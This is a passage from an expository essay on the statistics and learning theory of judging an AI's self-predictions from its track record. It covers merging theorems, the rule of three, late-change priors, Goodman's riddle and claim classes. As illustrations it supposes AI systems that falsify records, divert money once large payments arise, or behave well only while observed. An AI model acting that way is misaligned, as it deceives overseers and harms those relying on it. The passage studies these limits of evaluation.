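The evaluator still learns a good deal about the long run. After 1,000 tosses with equal numbers of heads and tails, P assigns a probability of 0.47 to a long-run share of heads between 0.49 and 0.51. After 10,000 such tosses the probability is 0.95, and it approaches 1 as the number of such tosses grows. So if an AI states its long-run share with a margin of error, this evaluator can come to believe the claim.

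Giving the exact value 1/2 positive prior probability restores strong merging for a fair coin. If the evaluator puts 0.1 on a fair coin and spreads the other 0.9 uniformly over the possible values of p, the distance over the whole future falls from 0.90 to 0.26 after 1,000 balanced tosses and to 0.10 after 10,000. But a prior can do this for only countably many values of p, so no prior merges strongly with every coin.

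Leike collects conditions for each kind of merging in terms of one ratio,

L_n = P(first n entries) / Q(first n entries).

If P gives every finite record a positive probability, strong merging holds exactly when L_n does not tend to 0. Weak merging holds if L_(n+1)/L_n tends to 1, and almost weak merging holds if (log L_n)/n tends to 0. With the uniform prior and a balanced record, L_n is about 1.25/√n, or 0.04 after 1,000 tosses. L_n tends to 0, so strong merging fails, but the proportional change in L_n from each new toss also tends to 0, so weak merging holds.

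### How far ahead a record reaches

The uniform prior also shows how the horizon and the length of the record trade off. After n balanced tosses, p has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of v = 1/(4(n + 3)) under the evaluator's probabilities. The evaluator's variance for the number of heads in the next h tosses has two parts. The randomness of the tosses contributes h(1/4 − v), and uncertainty about p contributes h²v. The total is

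(h/4) × [1 + (h − 1)/(n + 3)].

The true variance is h/4, so the evaluator's variance is too large by a factor of about 1 + h/n. The second part grows with the square of h because any error about p repeats on every toss. The table shows the effect after 1,000 balanced tosses. The distances in the last column use a bell-curve approximation.

| Horizon h | True standard deviation | Evaluator's standard deviation | Variance factor | d_n(h) |
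|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5.2 | 1.1 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 22 | 2.0 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 166 | 11 | 0.52 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 15,800 | 998 | 0.93 |

The distance rises toward 1 as the horizon grows if the record stays fixed, and falls toward 0 as the record grows if the horizon stays fixed.

A fair coin rarely lands heads exactly 500 times in 1,000 tosses, and the count is typically off by about 16. After 516 heads, the evaluator expects about 5,160 heads in the next 10,000 tosses, which is more than three true standard deviations too high. The evaluator's own standard deviation of 166 already allows for an error of that size, so the forecast isn't overconfident. A more precise forecast would require a longer record.

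The same factor applies whatever the violation rate is. Suppose an AI has violated its claim in 10 of 1,000 tasks, and the evaluator started with a uniform prior over violation rates. The evaluator expects about 110 violations in the next 10,000 tasks, give or take 35. Someone who knew the rate was 1.1% would expect 110, give or take 10.

In this model, an evaluator needs a record much longer than h tasks to trust a forecast over h tasks. The record must be about ten times as long as the horizon to keep the excess variance below 10%, so a claim about 10,000 tasks needs roughly 100,000 observed tasks. The evaluator in the previous section who considered only two violation rates did far better, coming within 0.04 of the AI's forecast for the entire future after 500 clean tasks, but that evaluator had ruled out every other rate before seeing any data.

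### Forecasts that stay wrong at rare times

*Learning the Ergodic Decomposition* (Al-Najjar and Shmaya, 2013) gives an example that separates weak from almost weak merging. The example is about wars and the economy, but it also applies to an AI that works in sessions. At each step there is a 50% chance that the session ends and a new one begins. Otherwise the AI does another task. Whether it behaves as it claimed it would on the kth task of a session depends only on k. The evaluator doesn't know the pattern and initially gives the AI a 50% chance of doing so for each k.

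Once a session has reached its kth task, the evaluator knows what the AI does on the kth task of every later session. But whenever a session runs longer than any before it, the evaluator is at 50-50 about what the AI does on the new task, which is certain under Q. The evaluator then puts the probability of a violation at 1/4, when the true value is 0 or 1/2. Record-length sessions keep occurring forever, so weak merging fails. But they become rare, with about nine in the first 1,000 steps and nineteen in the first million, so the average error tends to 0.

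These errors all occur in situations the AI has never been in. If long sessions are also where an AI is most likely to misbehave, a good average is a poor measure of the risk.

Al-Najjar and Shmaya prove that almost weak merging holds for stationary processes, a large class whose probabilities don't depend on when the observer starts watching. Roughly, an evaluator with a stationary prior will eventually forecast the near future as if they knew the long-run frequency of every pattern, except at rare times. Al-Najjar and Shmaya say stationarity suits a passive observer who starts at an unremarkable moment. An evaluator who starts watching on the day of a model's release, or who can have the model retrained, is not such an observer.

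### Which kinds of conduct an evaluator can learn

No prior merges weakly, or even almost weakly, with every process. Leike shows this by constructing, for any prior, a sequence in which the prior gives each entry a probability of at most 1/2. If a deterministic process produces this sequence, each entry has a true probability of 1, so the prior's forecast is off by at least 1/2 on every entry.

Noguchi works out exactly when a single prior can merge weakly with every process in a set. A conditioning rule sorts all possible records into finitely many classes, for example by whether the last task ended in a violation. A rule fits a process to within ε if the next-step probabilities after any two records in the same class differ by at most ε. Such a prior exists if and only if there is a countable list of rules such that, for each process in the set and each ε > 0, some rule on the list fits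 the process to within ε from some time on.

A single rule that puts all records in one class covers every constant violation rate. A list of rules based on the last task, the last two tasks, and so on covers every process in which the next step depends on a fixed number of recent tasks. An evaluator can therefore prepare for all these processes at once, without knowing how many past tasks matter.

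Miller and Sanchirico object to treating such conditions as mild. In *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, they prove that two priors drawn at random will, with probability one, have no chance of merging weakly. One way to draw a prior at random is to pick a next-step probability separately for every possible record. A forecaster with such a prior sees no connection between past and future, so it is unsurprising that two such forecasters fail to agree, and few evaluators would choose a prior that way. But the result shows that agreement comes from assumptions about which patterns are plausible. Bayes' rule does not supply those assumptions, so an evaluator has to defend them separately.

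### Merging and calibration tests

An evaluator can check calibration but not merging, because nobody can observe the true distribution Q. *Calibrated Forecasting and Merging* (Kalai, Lehrer and Smorodinsky, 1999) proves that notions of merging are equivalent to notions of calibration.

The tests are stricter than checking whether events given 90% happen nine times in ten. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* (Lehrer, 2001) defines them through checking rules. In the simplest version, a rule determines from the record so far whether to check the next task and which event to check for. The test compares the average forecast over the checked tasks with the share of them in which the event happened. A forecaster passes if the gap tends to 0 whenever the rule checks infinitely many tasks. Q passes every such test with Q-probability one.

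The AI in the earlier deadline example, which announced 90% before every task, passes a test that checks every task but fails one that checks only the deadline tasks, because its average forecast there is 90% and none of its records are honest.

Passing every test amounts to weak merging. If the next-step forecasts become accurate, their average over any endless set of checked tasks approaches the average of Q's probabilities, which matches the outcomes. Conversely, if the forecasts exceed Q's probabilities by 0.05 or more on infinitely many tasks, a rule that checks exactly those tasks exposes the gap. The tests for almost weak merging divide the accumulated error by the number of all tasks so far, so errors that become ever rarer no longer count.

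Counting correct guesses can miss errors in a forecaster's probabilities. Leike gives the example of a coin that lands heads a third of the time and a forecaster who puts the chance at a quarter. The forecaster and someone who knows the true chance would both guess tails every time, so they would make the same number of mistakes, even though the forecaster's probabilities never become accurate.

The equivalence is of limited use to an evaluator because it requires the forecasts to pass every test, including the one that checks them exactly where they are wrong, and nobody can write that test down without knowing Q. A real evaluator has a limited list of tests, and Lehrer proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the process can pass every test on any countable list.

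### When the near future is enough

Weak merging is enough for an evaluator who cares mainly about the near future. Noguchi makes this point about players who discount future payoffs. If an evaluator values each task 1% less than the one before, all the tasks after the next 500 together count for less than 1% of the total. An evaluator who reviews an AI's permissions every 100 tasks, and can withdraw them, needs only a 100-task forecast each time. But a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, so it has to consider everything that might follow.

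Even almost weak merging is enough for repeated decisions with modest stakes. Al-Najjar and Shmaya consider someone who chooses an action before every outcome, with payoffs between 0 and 1. If that person's beliefs merge almost weakly with the truth, then over a long enough run, the strategy that is best according to those beliefs earns an average payoff within any chosen margin of the best possible. Because payoffs are capped, no single mistake in 10,000 tasks can lower the average by more than 0.0001. The average would be the wrong measure if one violation could destroy a company's only backups.

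A promise never to do something falls outside weak merging altogether. Take an AI that in fact never violates its claim, and an evaluator with a uniform prior over violation rates. After n clean tasks, the evaluator's probability that the next h are also clean is

(n + 1) / (n + h + 1).

After 1,000 clean tasks, the evaluator's probability that the next h tasks will all be clean is 0.999 for h = 1, 0.91 for h = 100, 0.50 for h = 1,000 and 0.09 for h = 10,000. The true probability is 1 in each case. As h grows, the evaluator's probability tends to 0, so the evaluator gives probability 0 to every future task being clean. A longer clean record delays this decline but does not prevent it. To give a 95% probability to a clean run of h tasks, the evaluator needs a clean record about nineteen times as long.

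Leike shows how strong merging avoids this problem, using the old puzzle of how anyone could learn from finitely many ravens that all ravens are black. If all ravens are black, a learner whose prior gives the true process some positive weight will become increasingly certain that they are. Similarly, an evaluator who starts with 1% on a violation rate of exactly zero and spreads the other 99% uniformly over all possible rates will give "never" a probability of 0.91 after 1,000 tasks without a violation.

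## How long learning takes, and why late changes escape the record

Under the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, an evaluator's forecasts eventually become accurate if Q ≪ P, but the theorem gives no limit on how long this takes. If the evaluator gives Q itself a positive prior probability w, the expected sum of squared errors in their next-step forecasts, over an endless series of tasks, has an upper bound that depends only on w. This bound does not restrict when the errors occur, which matters a great deal if an AI might behave well for a long time and then change.

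### A limit on the total error

P is a weighted average of the evaluator's hypotheses, and one of them, with weight w, is Q. So P gives every record at least w times the probability that Q gives it:

ln(Q(record) / P(record)) ≤ ln(1/w).

The probability of a record is a product with one factor per task, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per task. Let q be the probability that Q gives to good conduct on a particular task, and p the evaluator's probability, both in light of the record so far. The expected value of that task's term under Q is the relative entropy,

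q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which is always at least 2(p − q)². Adding up the terms gives

expected sum of (p − q)² over all tasks ≤ ½ ln(1/w).

Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* proves this for any finite number of possible outcomes per task. That version adds the squared errors for every outcome and has a limit of ln(1/w). With two outcomes, the two squared errors are equal, so counting only one of them halves the limit.

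For w = 0.01 the limit is about 2.3. The expected number of tasks on which the forecast is off by 0.1 or more is therefore at most 230, and for errors of 0.5 or more it is at most 9. The limit rises slowly as the prior weight w gets smaller. Halving w adds only 0.35, and a weight of one in a million gives a limit of 6.9.

Since this limits an average over sequences, an unlucky sequence can exceed it. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) points out that Markov's inequality gives only a weak limit for individual sequences. When w = 0.01, it gives a limit of 46 that holds with 95% probability. Hutter (2007) reports a sharper result in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* that lowers this to about 10.6. Leike also derives a simple cap on wrong guesses for the case where Q is deterministic. Each time the evaluator guesses the more probable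 outcome and is wrong, what happened had probability at most 1/2 under P, so P's probability for the whole record falls by at least half. That probability can never fall below w, so an evaluator with w = 0.01 guesses wrong at most six times.

Those six wrong guesses could come at any time. Suppose an AI behaves as it claimed for exactly 10,000 tasks and violates its claim on every task after that. The evaluator started with a weight of 0.01 on this hypothesis and 0.99 on "no violation ever". Both hypotheses predict the same behavior for the first 10,000 tasks, so every forecast is perfect. On task 10,001, the evaluator gives a probability of 0.01 to a violation that is certain to happen. After that, the evaluator knows which hypothesis is right and makes no more errors. The total squared error is 0.98, which is well within the limit and would have been the same if the change had come on task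 11 or task one billion. Hutter writes that after a fixed number of observations, such bounds "give no guarantee on the next instance".

The evaluator can restart the calculation after any record, using Q's weight at that point. In this example the weight is still 0.01 after 10,000 accurate forecasts, because both hypotheses gave that record a probability of 1. The limit on the errors still to come therefore remains 2.3.

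If Q has zero weight, this limit does not apply, and large errors can recur forever, as in the previous section's example of an AI that works in sessions.

If tasks are independent and the violation rate is constant, Hutter gives a bound on the expected squared error on task n that falls in proportion to 1/n. These are strong assumptions about an AI, but evaluators make them whenever they use a test with no violations to make a claim about the violation rate.

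### The rule of three

If an AI violates its claim with probability v on each task, independently of the other tasks, the chance of no violations in n tasks is (1 − v)^n. This chance is 5% when v is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if there are no violations in n tasks, the 95% upper limit on v is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

To support "fewer than one violation in 100", an evaluator needs 299 trials without a violation. "Fewer than one in 1,000" takes about 3,000 trials, and "fewer than one in 100,000" takes about 300,000, or 300 days at 1,000 checked tasks a day. A single violation raises the upper limit on the violation rate to about 4.7 divided by the number of trials, so the evaluator would then need about 474,000 trials to support "fewer than one in 100,000".

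Drug-safety specialists use the rule for side effects that no trial participant has had. Medical authors have discussed it since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The same calculation applies to self-driving cars, but with larger numbers. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles, and *Certified Control* (2021) cites an estimate that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that they do better. By then, Waymo's cars had driven about 20 million miles.

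The 95% describes how surprising the clean record would be if the rate were above the limit. It is not the probability that the rate is below the limit, which depends on the prior. The two agree under a uniform prior over rates, where an evaluator who has seen 1,000 clean tasks gives a probability of 0.95 to a rate below 0.003. Another prior can give a very different forecast. Hutter considers an evaluator who puts half the prior on a rate of exactly zero and spreads the other half uniformly. After n clean tasks, this evaluator's probability of a violation on the next one is 1/(n + 2)². After 1,000 tasks, that is about one in a million, compared with about one in a thousand under the uniform prior alone.

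Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a clean result, meaning no violations, favors the lower of two violation rates when one is half the other. The example uses 520 harmful requests, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough to test for common kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for the rare, catastrophic kinds.

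Running more trials is one remedy, but a more discriminating test often needs fewer trials. Kaur imagines a procedure that would bring out the harm nine times in ten if the model were unsafe and one time in ten if it were acceptable. A single failure to bring out the harm would then be as much evidence that the model is acceptable as about 4,400 clean replies to ordinary benchmark prompts at the 0.1% rate. The evaluator would have to know both chances, though, because a procedure that brings out the harm nine times in ten in safe and unsafe models alike provides no evidence.

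### What counts as a trial

An AI's violations may well not be independent. If tasks come in batches of 100, and the AI violates its claim either throughout a batch or not at all, 300,000 clean tasks amount to only 3,000 trials. They then support an upper limit of one violating batch in 1,000, a hundred times weaker than if the tasks were independent. An evaluator who is unsure whether tasks are independent can include that doubt in the calculation. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) does so by considering a wider set of processes and then drawing the most pessimistic conclusion the evidence allows.

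The trials must also match the conditions the claim applies to, including settings that an evaluator may not think of as conditions. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compares a small Meta model's replies to the same harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. A single reply matched the model's majority behavior on a prompt 92.5% of the time. Three replies per prompt raised this to 95%. So even if a model answers every prompt well when tested once on each, it may usually answer some of them badly.

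Finally, a violation enters the record only if somebody notices it. When a drug trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If audits miss half of all false records, the upper limit on the rate of false records after n clean audits is 6/n.

### Changes that depend on time

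The rule of three also assumes that the violation rate stays the same. Under a late-change hypothesis, the AI behaves as it claimed until some time or condition is reached, then departs from the claim. A clean record can be strong evidence against such a change or no evidence at all, depending on what would trigger it.

Start with changes that depend only on the task number. An evaluator gives 0.9 to "no change ever" and spreads the remaining 0.1 over the possible times, with a prior of 0.1/(t(t + 1)) on the first violation coming at task t. Since 1/(t(t + 1)) equals 1/t − 1/(t + 1), neighboring terms cancel when the evaluator adds them up. The whole series comes to 0.1, and the part after task n comes to 0.1/(n + 1). A record of n clean tasks rules out every change up to task n and has a probability of 1 under each remaining hypothesis. Bayes' rule then gives

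P(later change | n clean tasks) = (0.1/(n + 1)) / (0.9 + 0.1/(n + 1)) = 1/(9n + 10).

After 1,000 clean tasks this is 1/9,010, or about 0.0001, and half of that remaining probability is on changes after task 2,000.

The fall from 0.1 to 0.0001 is due as much to the prior as to the record. This evaluator put half of the 0.1 on a violation in the first task and 91% of it on a violation in the first ten, so a few clean tasks removed most of it. Another evaluator might spread the same 0.1 evenly over the first million tasks.

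| Clean tasks so far | Chance of a later change, prior 0.1/(t(t + 1)) | Chance of a later change, 0.1 spread evenly over the first million tasks | Chance that the AI would change under a condition that has not occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0999 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.000001 | 0.091 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000001 | 0 | 0.1 |

A prior's weights over the task numbers cannot add up to more than 1, so the total weight left for later tasks must eventually become small. A long enough clean record therefore always makes a later change of this kind improbable. But "long enough" might be a thousand tasks or ten million. The record doesn't help us choose between the two priors, because both evaluators expected it with a probability of at least 0.9.

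An evaluator may be able to defend the figure of 0.9 but not any particular way of spreading the remaining 0.1 across possible times of change. Reliability engineers handle similar problems by calculating the worst case over every prior that fits what the assessor is prepared to assert. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) does this for the probability that software will run without failure in the future, modeling failures as independent events with a constant probability. When the same method is applied to times of change, the worst prior places the entire 0.1 just after the end of whatever record the evaluator has collected, so the chance of a later change is still 0.1.

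### Changes that wait for a condition

The last column of the table shows a change triggered by an event that has not happened yet. For example, an AI that handles small payments honestly might divert money the first time it can move more than a million dollars. If no such payment has come up, a clean record has a probability of 1 whether or not the AI would divert the money. Under Bayes' rule, the probability that it would therefore stays at 0.1, whether the record covers a thousand tasks or a billion.

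This is compatible with the merging theorem. The evaluator gave the truth a positive prior, so their forecasts will become accurate once they see what the AI does with the large payment. Their forecasts may remain wrong until then, however long that takes, and the first evidence would be the diverted money.

A clean record is evidence about how an AI behaves under conditions that have probably come up. If a condition arises independently on a fraction c of tasks, the chance that it has not arisen in n tasks is (1 − c)^n. By the rule of three, an evaluator can be 95% confident that a record of n tasks includes the condition only if c is above about 3/n. So 1,000 clean tasks are reasonable evidence about conditions that arise once in 300 tasks, including ones nobody has thought of, but very little evidence about conditions that arise once in 100,000.

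An evaluator who has thought of the condition can test it instead of waiting for it to occur, for example by staging a large payment. If the AI behaves well, that is evidence that a change is less likely, provided the AI responds to the test as it would to a real payment. This assumption fails if the condition is the absence of observation, since an AI may have a motive to keep its word while someone is watching. The record then covers only the situation in which the AI behaves well.

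### Goodman's riddle

Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" raises the same difficulty. Goodman defined "grue" to apply to things examined before a certain time if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that time is both green and grue. This evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first claim predicts that emeralds first examined later will be green, and the second predicts that they will be blue. There is a different version of grue for each possible time of change, just as there is a different late-change hypothesis for each task number.

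The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* gives a reason to predict green without treating grue as less plausible from the outset. Assume that either all emeralds are green or all are grue, meaning that the ones we observe are green until some time and blue afterward. If we believe "green" until a blue emerald turns up and then switch to the version of grue that fits, we end with the right answer in every possible case. Someone who always expects the color to change next never reaches the right answer if all emeralds are green.

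An evaluator can adopt the same policy and believe the AI's claim until the first violation. The policy still guarantees the right belief in the end, but if the AI is going to change, the evaluator finds out only after the change. If the AI never changes, the evaluator is right all along but never becomes certain of it. The encyclopedia quotes William James as saying that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer. The policy suits an inquirer who can tolerate being wrong in the meantime, as with emeralds, but it may not suit an evaluator deciding whether to let an AI move a million dollars.

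A prior that favors simple hypotheses gives a different answer. Hutter defends one that gives each hypothesis a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. "No change ever" has a short program. A program for "change on task 48,731" must also contain that number, so it is longer and the hypothesis gets less weight. A forecaster with this prior who has seen only good conduct soon expects more of it. But some large numbers are also simple, and Hutter shows that this forecaster considers a break more likely at observation 2^20 than at a typical observation whose number is about that size. Hutter admits this looks odd but doesn't find it absurd, and mentions the software failures people expected on January 1, 2000.

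A prior that favors short programs is less reassuring about changes that depend on a condition. If an AI already tracks whether anyone is checking its work, describing a version that behaves differently when nobody is checking may take only a few more bits. The prior would then give that hypothesis far more weight than a change on task 48,731, and a record of supervised work would never reduce that weight.

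### What an update does to the record

Updating a model changes the process that produces its behavior, so the old version's record is relevant to the new version only if the evaluator assumes some link between them. Without that assumption, the evaluator has to start a new record after each update. If a developer replaces its models every few months, as OpenAI did when it moved conversations from GPT-5.1 to later models, an evaluator who needs 300 days to collect 300,000 clean trials may never finish.

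The usual assumption is that the new version is no worse than the old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate what this assumption is worth when the assessor isn't certain of it. Let a be the failure rate of the old system, which the assessor knows exactly, and c the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse. In the worst case, the expected failure rate of the new system is

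1 − c(1 − a).

With a rate of one in 100,000 for the old model and 95% confidence in the link, this comes to 0.05. It would still be 0.05 if the old model had never failed. The worst case is extreme because it assumes that a new system, if worse, fails every time. If the evaluator can show that even a worse version would violate its claim on no more than 1% of tasks, the figure falls to about 0.0005. That is still fifty times the old rate, and almost all of it comes from the 5% doubt about the update.

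An evaluator who is certain that a new version of a model is no worse than the old one still isn't justified in using the old version's reliability as a prior for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues prove that doing so can make the assessment too optimistic once the new system has passed some tests. Suppose the old model was, before testing, equally likely to be flawless or to violate its claim on 10% of tasks. If the evaluator gives the new model the same prior and then sees 100 clean tests, the expected violation rate is about three in a million, because a model with a 10% rate would almost certainly have failed at least one. But the update may have only reduced the 10% rate to 1%, which makes the remaining fault harder to find. A model with a 1% rate passes all 100 tests more than a third of the time, so the expected rate after the tests would be about three in a thousand.

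An evaluator can give an old record partial credit instead of keeping all of it or throwing it away. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much credit to give when a self-driving car moves from winter to summer conditions. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 80% confidence for each season that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. They want to show that it fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the probability that this is true is at least 0.844 under these assumptions. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises that lower bound to about 0.899, as much as roughly 120 more summer scenarios would.

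More winter driving would add little, because the probability levels off at a value that depends on the assumptions. To go beyond that value, an evaluator would need better grounds for thinking summer is no worse, such as weather and traffic statistics. In the example, dangerous combinations of conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones. It is much less clear what the corresponding statistics would be for a retrained AI. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the car itself unchanged in their analysis and leave software updates to future work.

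## Claims that can be refuted, confirmed or never settled

Formal learning theory classifies claims by what a growing record can show about them. For example, the record can disprove "I will never falsify a record" but cannot prove it. Learning theorists ask whether any method of drawing conclusions from the record can guarantee the right answer to a given question, and in what sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the theory to work by Hilary Putnam and Mark Gold in the 1960s. The philosopher Kevin Kelly later connected it with topology, a branch of mathematics that deals with limits. The merging theorems guarantee success with probability one, whereas most of formal learning theory uses no probabilities and requires success on every sequence the evaluator considers possible.

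### Claims as sets of sequences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Basic Formal Definitions* treats a claim as the set of infinite sequences on which it is true. If 1 stands for a task in which the AI falsifies no record, "I will never falsify a record" is true only on the sequence of all 1s. "I will falsify no record in the next 100 tasks" is true on every sequence that begins with a hundred 1s. A finite series of observations corresponds to the set of all infinite sequences that begin with it. The observations establish a claim if it is true on all of those sequences, and disprove it if it is true on none.

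A claim is verifiable if some finite record would prove it whenever it is true, and refutable if some finite record would disprove it whenever it is false. A claim with both properties is decidable.

*Epistemology, Reliable Inquiry and Topology* (Schulte and Juhl, 1996) uses topology to describe which claims can be refuted or verified. A sequence is a limit point of a claim if every finite beginning of the sequence could continue in a way that makes the claim true. For example, an endless sequence of honest records is a limit point of the claim "I will falsify a record at some point", because a false record could follow any number of honest ones. The claim is false on that sequence, but no finite beginning of the sequence would disprove it. A claim is therefore refutable exactly when it is true on all its limit points. The sequences that make a refutable claim true form what topologists call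 a closed set. Those that make a verifiable claim true form an open set, which is a set whose complement is closed.

Combining claims can produce a claim of a different class. The claims "record 1 will be honest", "record 2 will be honest" and so on are each decidable, and so is any finite number of them joined by "and". But joining the whole infinite series gives the claim "no record will ever be dishonest", which no finite number of records can establish.

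A claim can also look decidable when it isn't. Suppose an AI says, "My first false record, if I ever make one, will be harmless." The first false record would settle this, but there may never be one. Schulte and Juhl report a theorem that rules out decidable claims with no fixed deadline. If each task has finitely many possible outcomes and the record is certain to settle a claim eventually, it will do so by a fixed deadline, whatever happens.

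A false claim may never be refuted, even if it could be refuted at any time. Suppose an AI says, "I will ask for help at some point, and I will never falsify a record." Falsifying a record on any task would refute the claim. But if the AI never does either, the claim is false and its behavior up to any given point doesn't disprove it, because it could still ask for help later.

### Success without certainty

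Many claims are neither verifiable nor refutable, but an evaluator may still be able to reach the truth about them without knowing when they have done so. Suppose the evaluator announces "true" or "false" after every task. They decide a claim in the limit if, on every possible sequence, the announcements eventually settle on the right answer. They verify it in the limit if the announcements settle on "true" exactly when the claim is true, and refute it in the limit if the announcements settle on "false" exactly when it is false.

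| Self-prediction | Class | What the evaluator can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| "I will falsify no record in the next 100 tasks" | decidable | certainty by task 100 |
| "I will never falsify a record" | refutable only | certainty if it is false |
| "At some point I will report a mistake of my own" | verifiable only | certainty if it is true |
| "I will report between one and three mistakes in all" | decidable in the limit | announcements that settle on the right answer |
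| "From some point on, all my records will be honest" | verifiable only in the limit | announcements that settle on "true" exactly when it is true |
| "I will never stop reporting mistakes" | refutable only in the limit | announcements that settle on "false" exactly when it is false |
| "In the long run, 1% of my records will be false" | verifiable only gradually | a degree of confidence that tends to 1 exactly when it is true |

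For "between one and three mistakes", the evaluator says "false" until the first reported mistake, "true" after it, and "false" again after a fourth, changing their mind at most twice. For "from some point on", the evaluator can say "true" after every honest record and "false" after every false one. If false records eventually stop, the evaluator settles on "true". If they never stop, the evaluator says "false" infinitely often but may also say "true" infinitely often.

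*The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* matches these classes to levels of the Borel hierarchy, a standard ranking of sets by complexity. Verifiable and refutable claims are on the first level, and their counterparts in the limit are on the second. A claim's level depends on how many times its definition alternates between "for some" and "for every". The claim about a 1% long-run share means that for every margin of error, there is some task such that for every later task, the share of false records is within that margin of 1%. These three alternating parts put the claim on the third level, in the class called Π3.

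Kelly's *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996) includes a weaker kind of success, gradual verification, that suits this level. For the 1% claim, the evaluator can announce a confidence of 1 minus the gap between the share so far and 0.01. This confidence tends to 1 if and only if the share tends to 1%. It is a poor guide to action, because a confidence of 0.999 today is compatible with any long-run share.

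### Sequences that defeat the evaluator

An evaluator can't do better than the table allows, because for any method meant to do better, an adversary can construct a sequence of records on which it fails. The simplest case is a "never" claim. Suppose the evaluator declares the claim established after n honest records. However large n is, the adversary can supply n honest records followed by a false one.

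No rule for judging the claim "From some point on, all my records will be honest" is guaranteed to settle on the correct answer. Suppose the evaluator says "true" whenever the last 1,000 records were honest, and "false" otherwise. If every 1,001st record is false, the evaluator switches between the two answers forever. Schulte and Juhl use the question of whether there are finitely many kinds of elementary particle to show that every other rule has the same weakness. For the claim about records, an adversary can choose each record in response to the evaluator's answers. The adversary supplies false records until the evaluator says "false", then honest ones until the evaluator says "true", and so on. If the evaluator ever stops switching, the adversary keeps supplying the same kind of record forever, and the final answer is wrong. Otherwise the evaluator never settles.

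For a long-run share of 1%, an adversary can defeat even an evaluator who only wants to verify the claim in the limit. The adversary keeps the share of false records near 2% until the evaluator says "false", then near 1.5% until they say it again, then near 1.25%, and so on. If the evaluator ever stops saying "false", the adversary holds the share at its current level, and the evaluator settles on "true" for a false claim. If the evaluator never stops, the share tends to 1%, so the evaluator keeps rejecting a true claim.

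### How background assumptions help

These constructions assume that any sequence is possible. Ruling out some sequences can move a claim to an easier class. If a developer will retire a model after 10,000 tasks, the claim that the model will never falsify a record covers only those tasks and is decidable. The claim is also decidable if the evaluator knows that the AI will either falsify a record within its first 10,000 tasks or never do so.

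A claim that an AI's records will be honest "from some point on" is easier to evaluate if the number of switches between honest and false records is limited. If the AI switches at most four times, the evaluator can answer "true" whenever the latest record is honest and "false" whenever it isn't. The answer will change at most four times before settling on the correct one, and if a fourth switch occurs, the evaluator knows the answer for certain. Without a limit, the claim is still decidable in the limit if the evaluator can assume that either the honest records or the false ones eventually stop.

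Claims about long-run shares are much easier to judge when there are only a few candidates. Schulte and Juhl consider a coin whose long-run share of heads is either 1/4 or 3/4. Choosing whichever is closer to the share so far must eventually lead to the right answer and stay there. The same rule works for an AI whose long-run share of violations is either one in 1,000 or one in 100. Keeping the first guess until the record disproves it would fail if that guess were wrong, because any finite record is consistent with both shares.

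Assuming that violations are independent and have a constant probability also lets the evaluator accept a small chance of error. *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (Genin and Kelly, 2017) extends the theory to such random samples. A claim is statistically verifiable if, for any error rate the evaluator chooses, some test wrongly accepts the claim no more often than that, and becomes more likely to accept it when it is true as the sample grows. "My violation rate is below one in 1,000" is verifiable in this sense, but "My violation rate is exactly zero" isn't, because an AI with a rate of one in 100n would complete n tasks without a violation 99% of the time. A test that usually accepts a zero rate after n clean tasks would therefore usually accept this rate too.

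The assumptions are themselves claims about the sequence, and an evaluator may be unable to check them. A fifth switch would refute the assumption that there will be at most four. No finite record can disprove the assumption that either the honest records or the false ones will eventually stop. This second assumption is weaker and so more likely to be true, but the evaluator would get no warning if it were false. Assuming an end date is much safer because the developer can enforce it.

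### High probability without verification

A Bayesian evaluator can become nearly certain of "never" even though no finite record verifies it. Let w be the prior probability of "never", and r_n the prior probability that the first violation comes after task n. After n clean tasks,

P(never | n clean tasks) = w / (w + r_n).

r_n must tend to 0 as n grows, as with the late-change priors in the previous section, so if w is positive, the probability of "never" tends to 1. Verifying "never" would require r_n to be exactly zero, but "never" is highly probable once r_n is small compared with w.

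On this claim, the evaluator with a positive w also succeeds on every sequence, because any violation would reduce the probability of "never" to 0. Cory Juhl proved more generally that, for records with two possible outcomes per task, if some method can decide a claim in the limit, a Bayesian with a prior suited to that claim can too. A uniform prior over violation rates does not suit "never", however.

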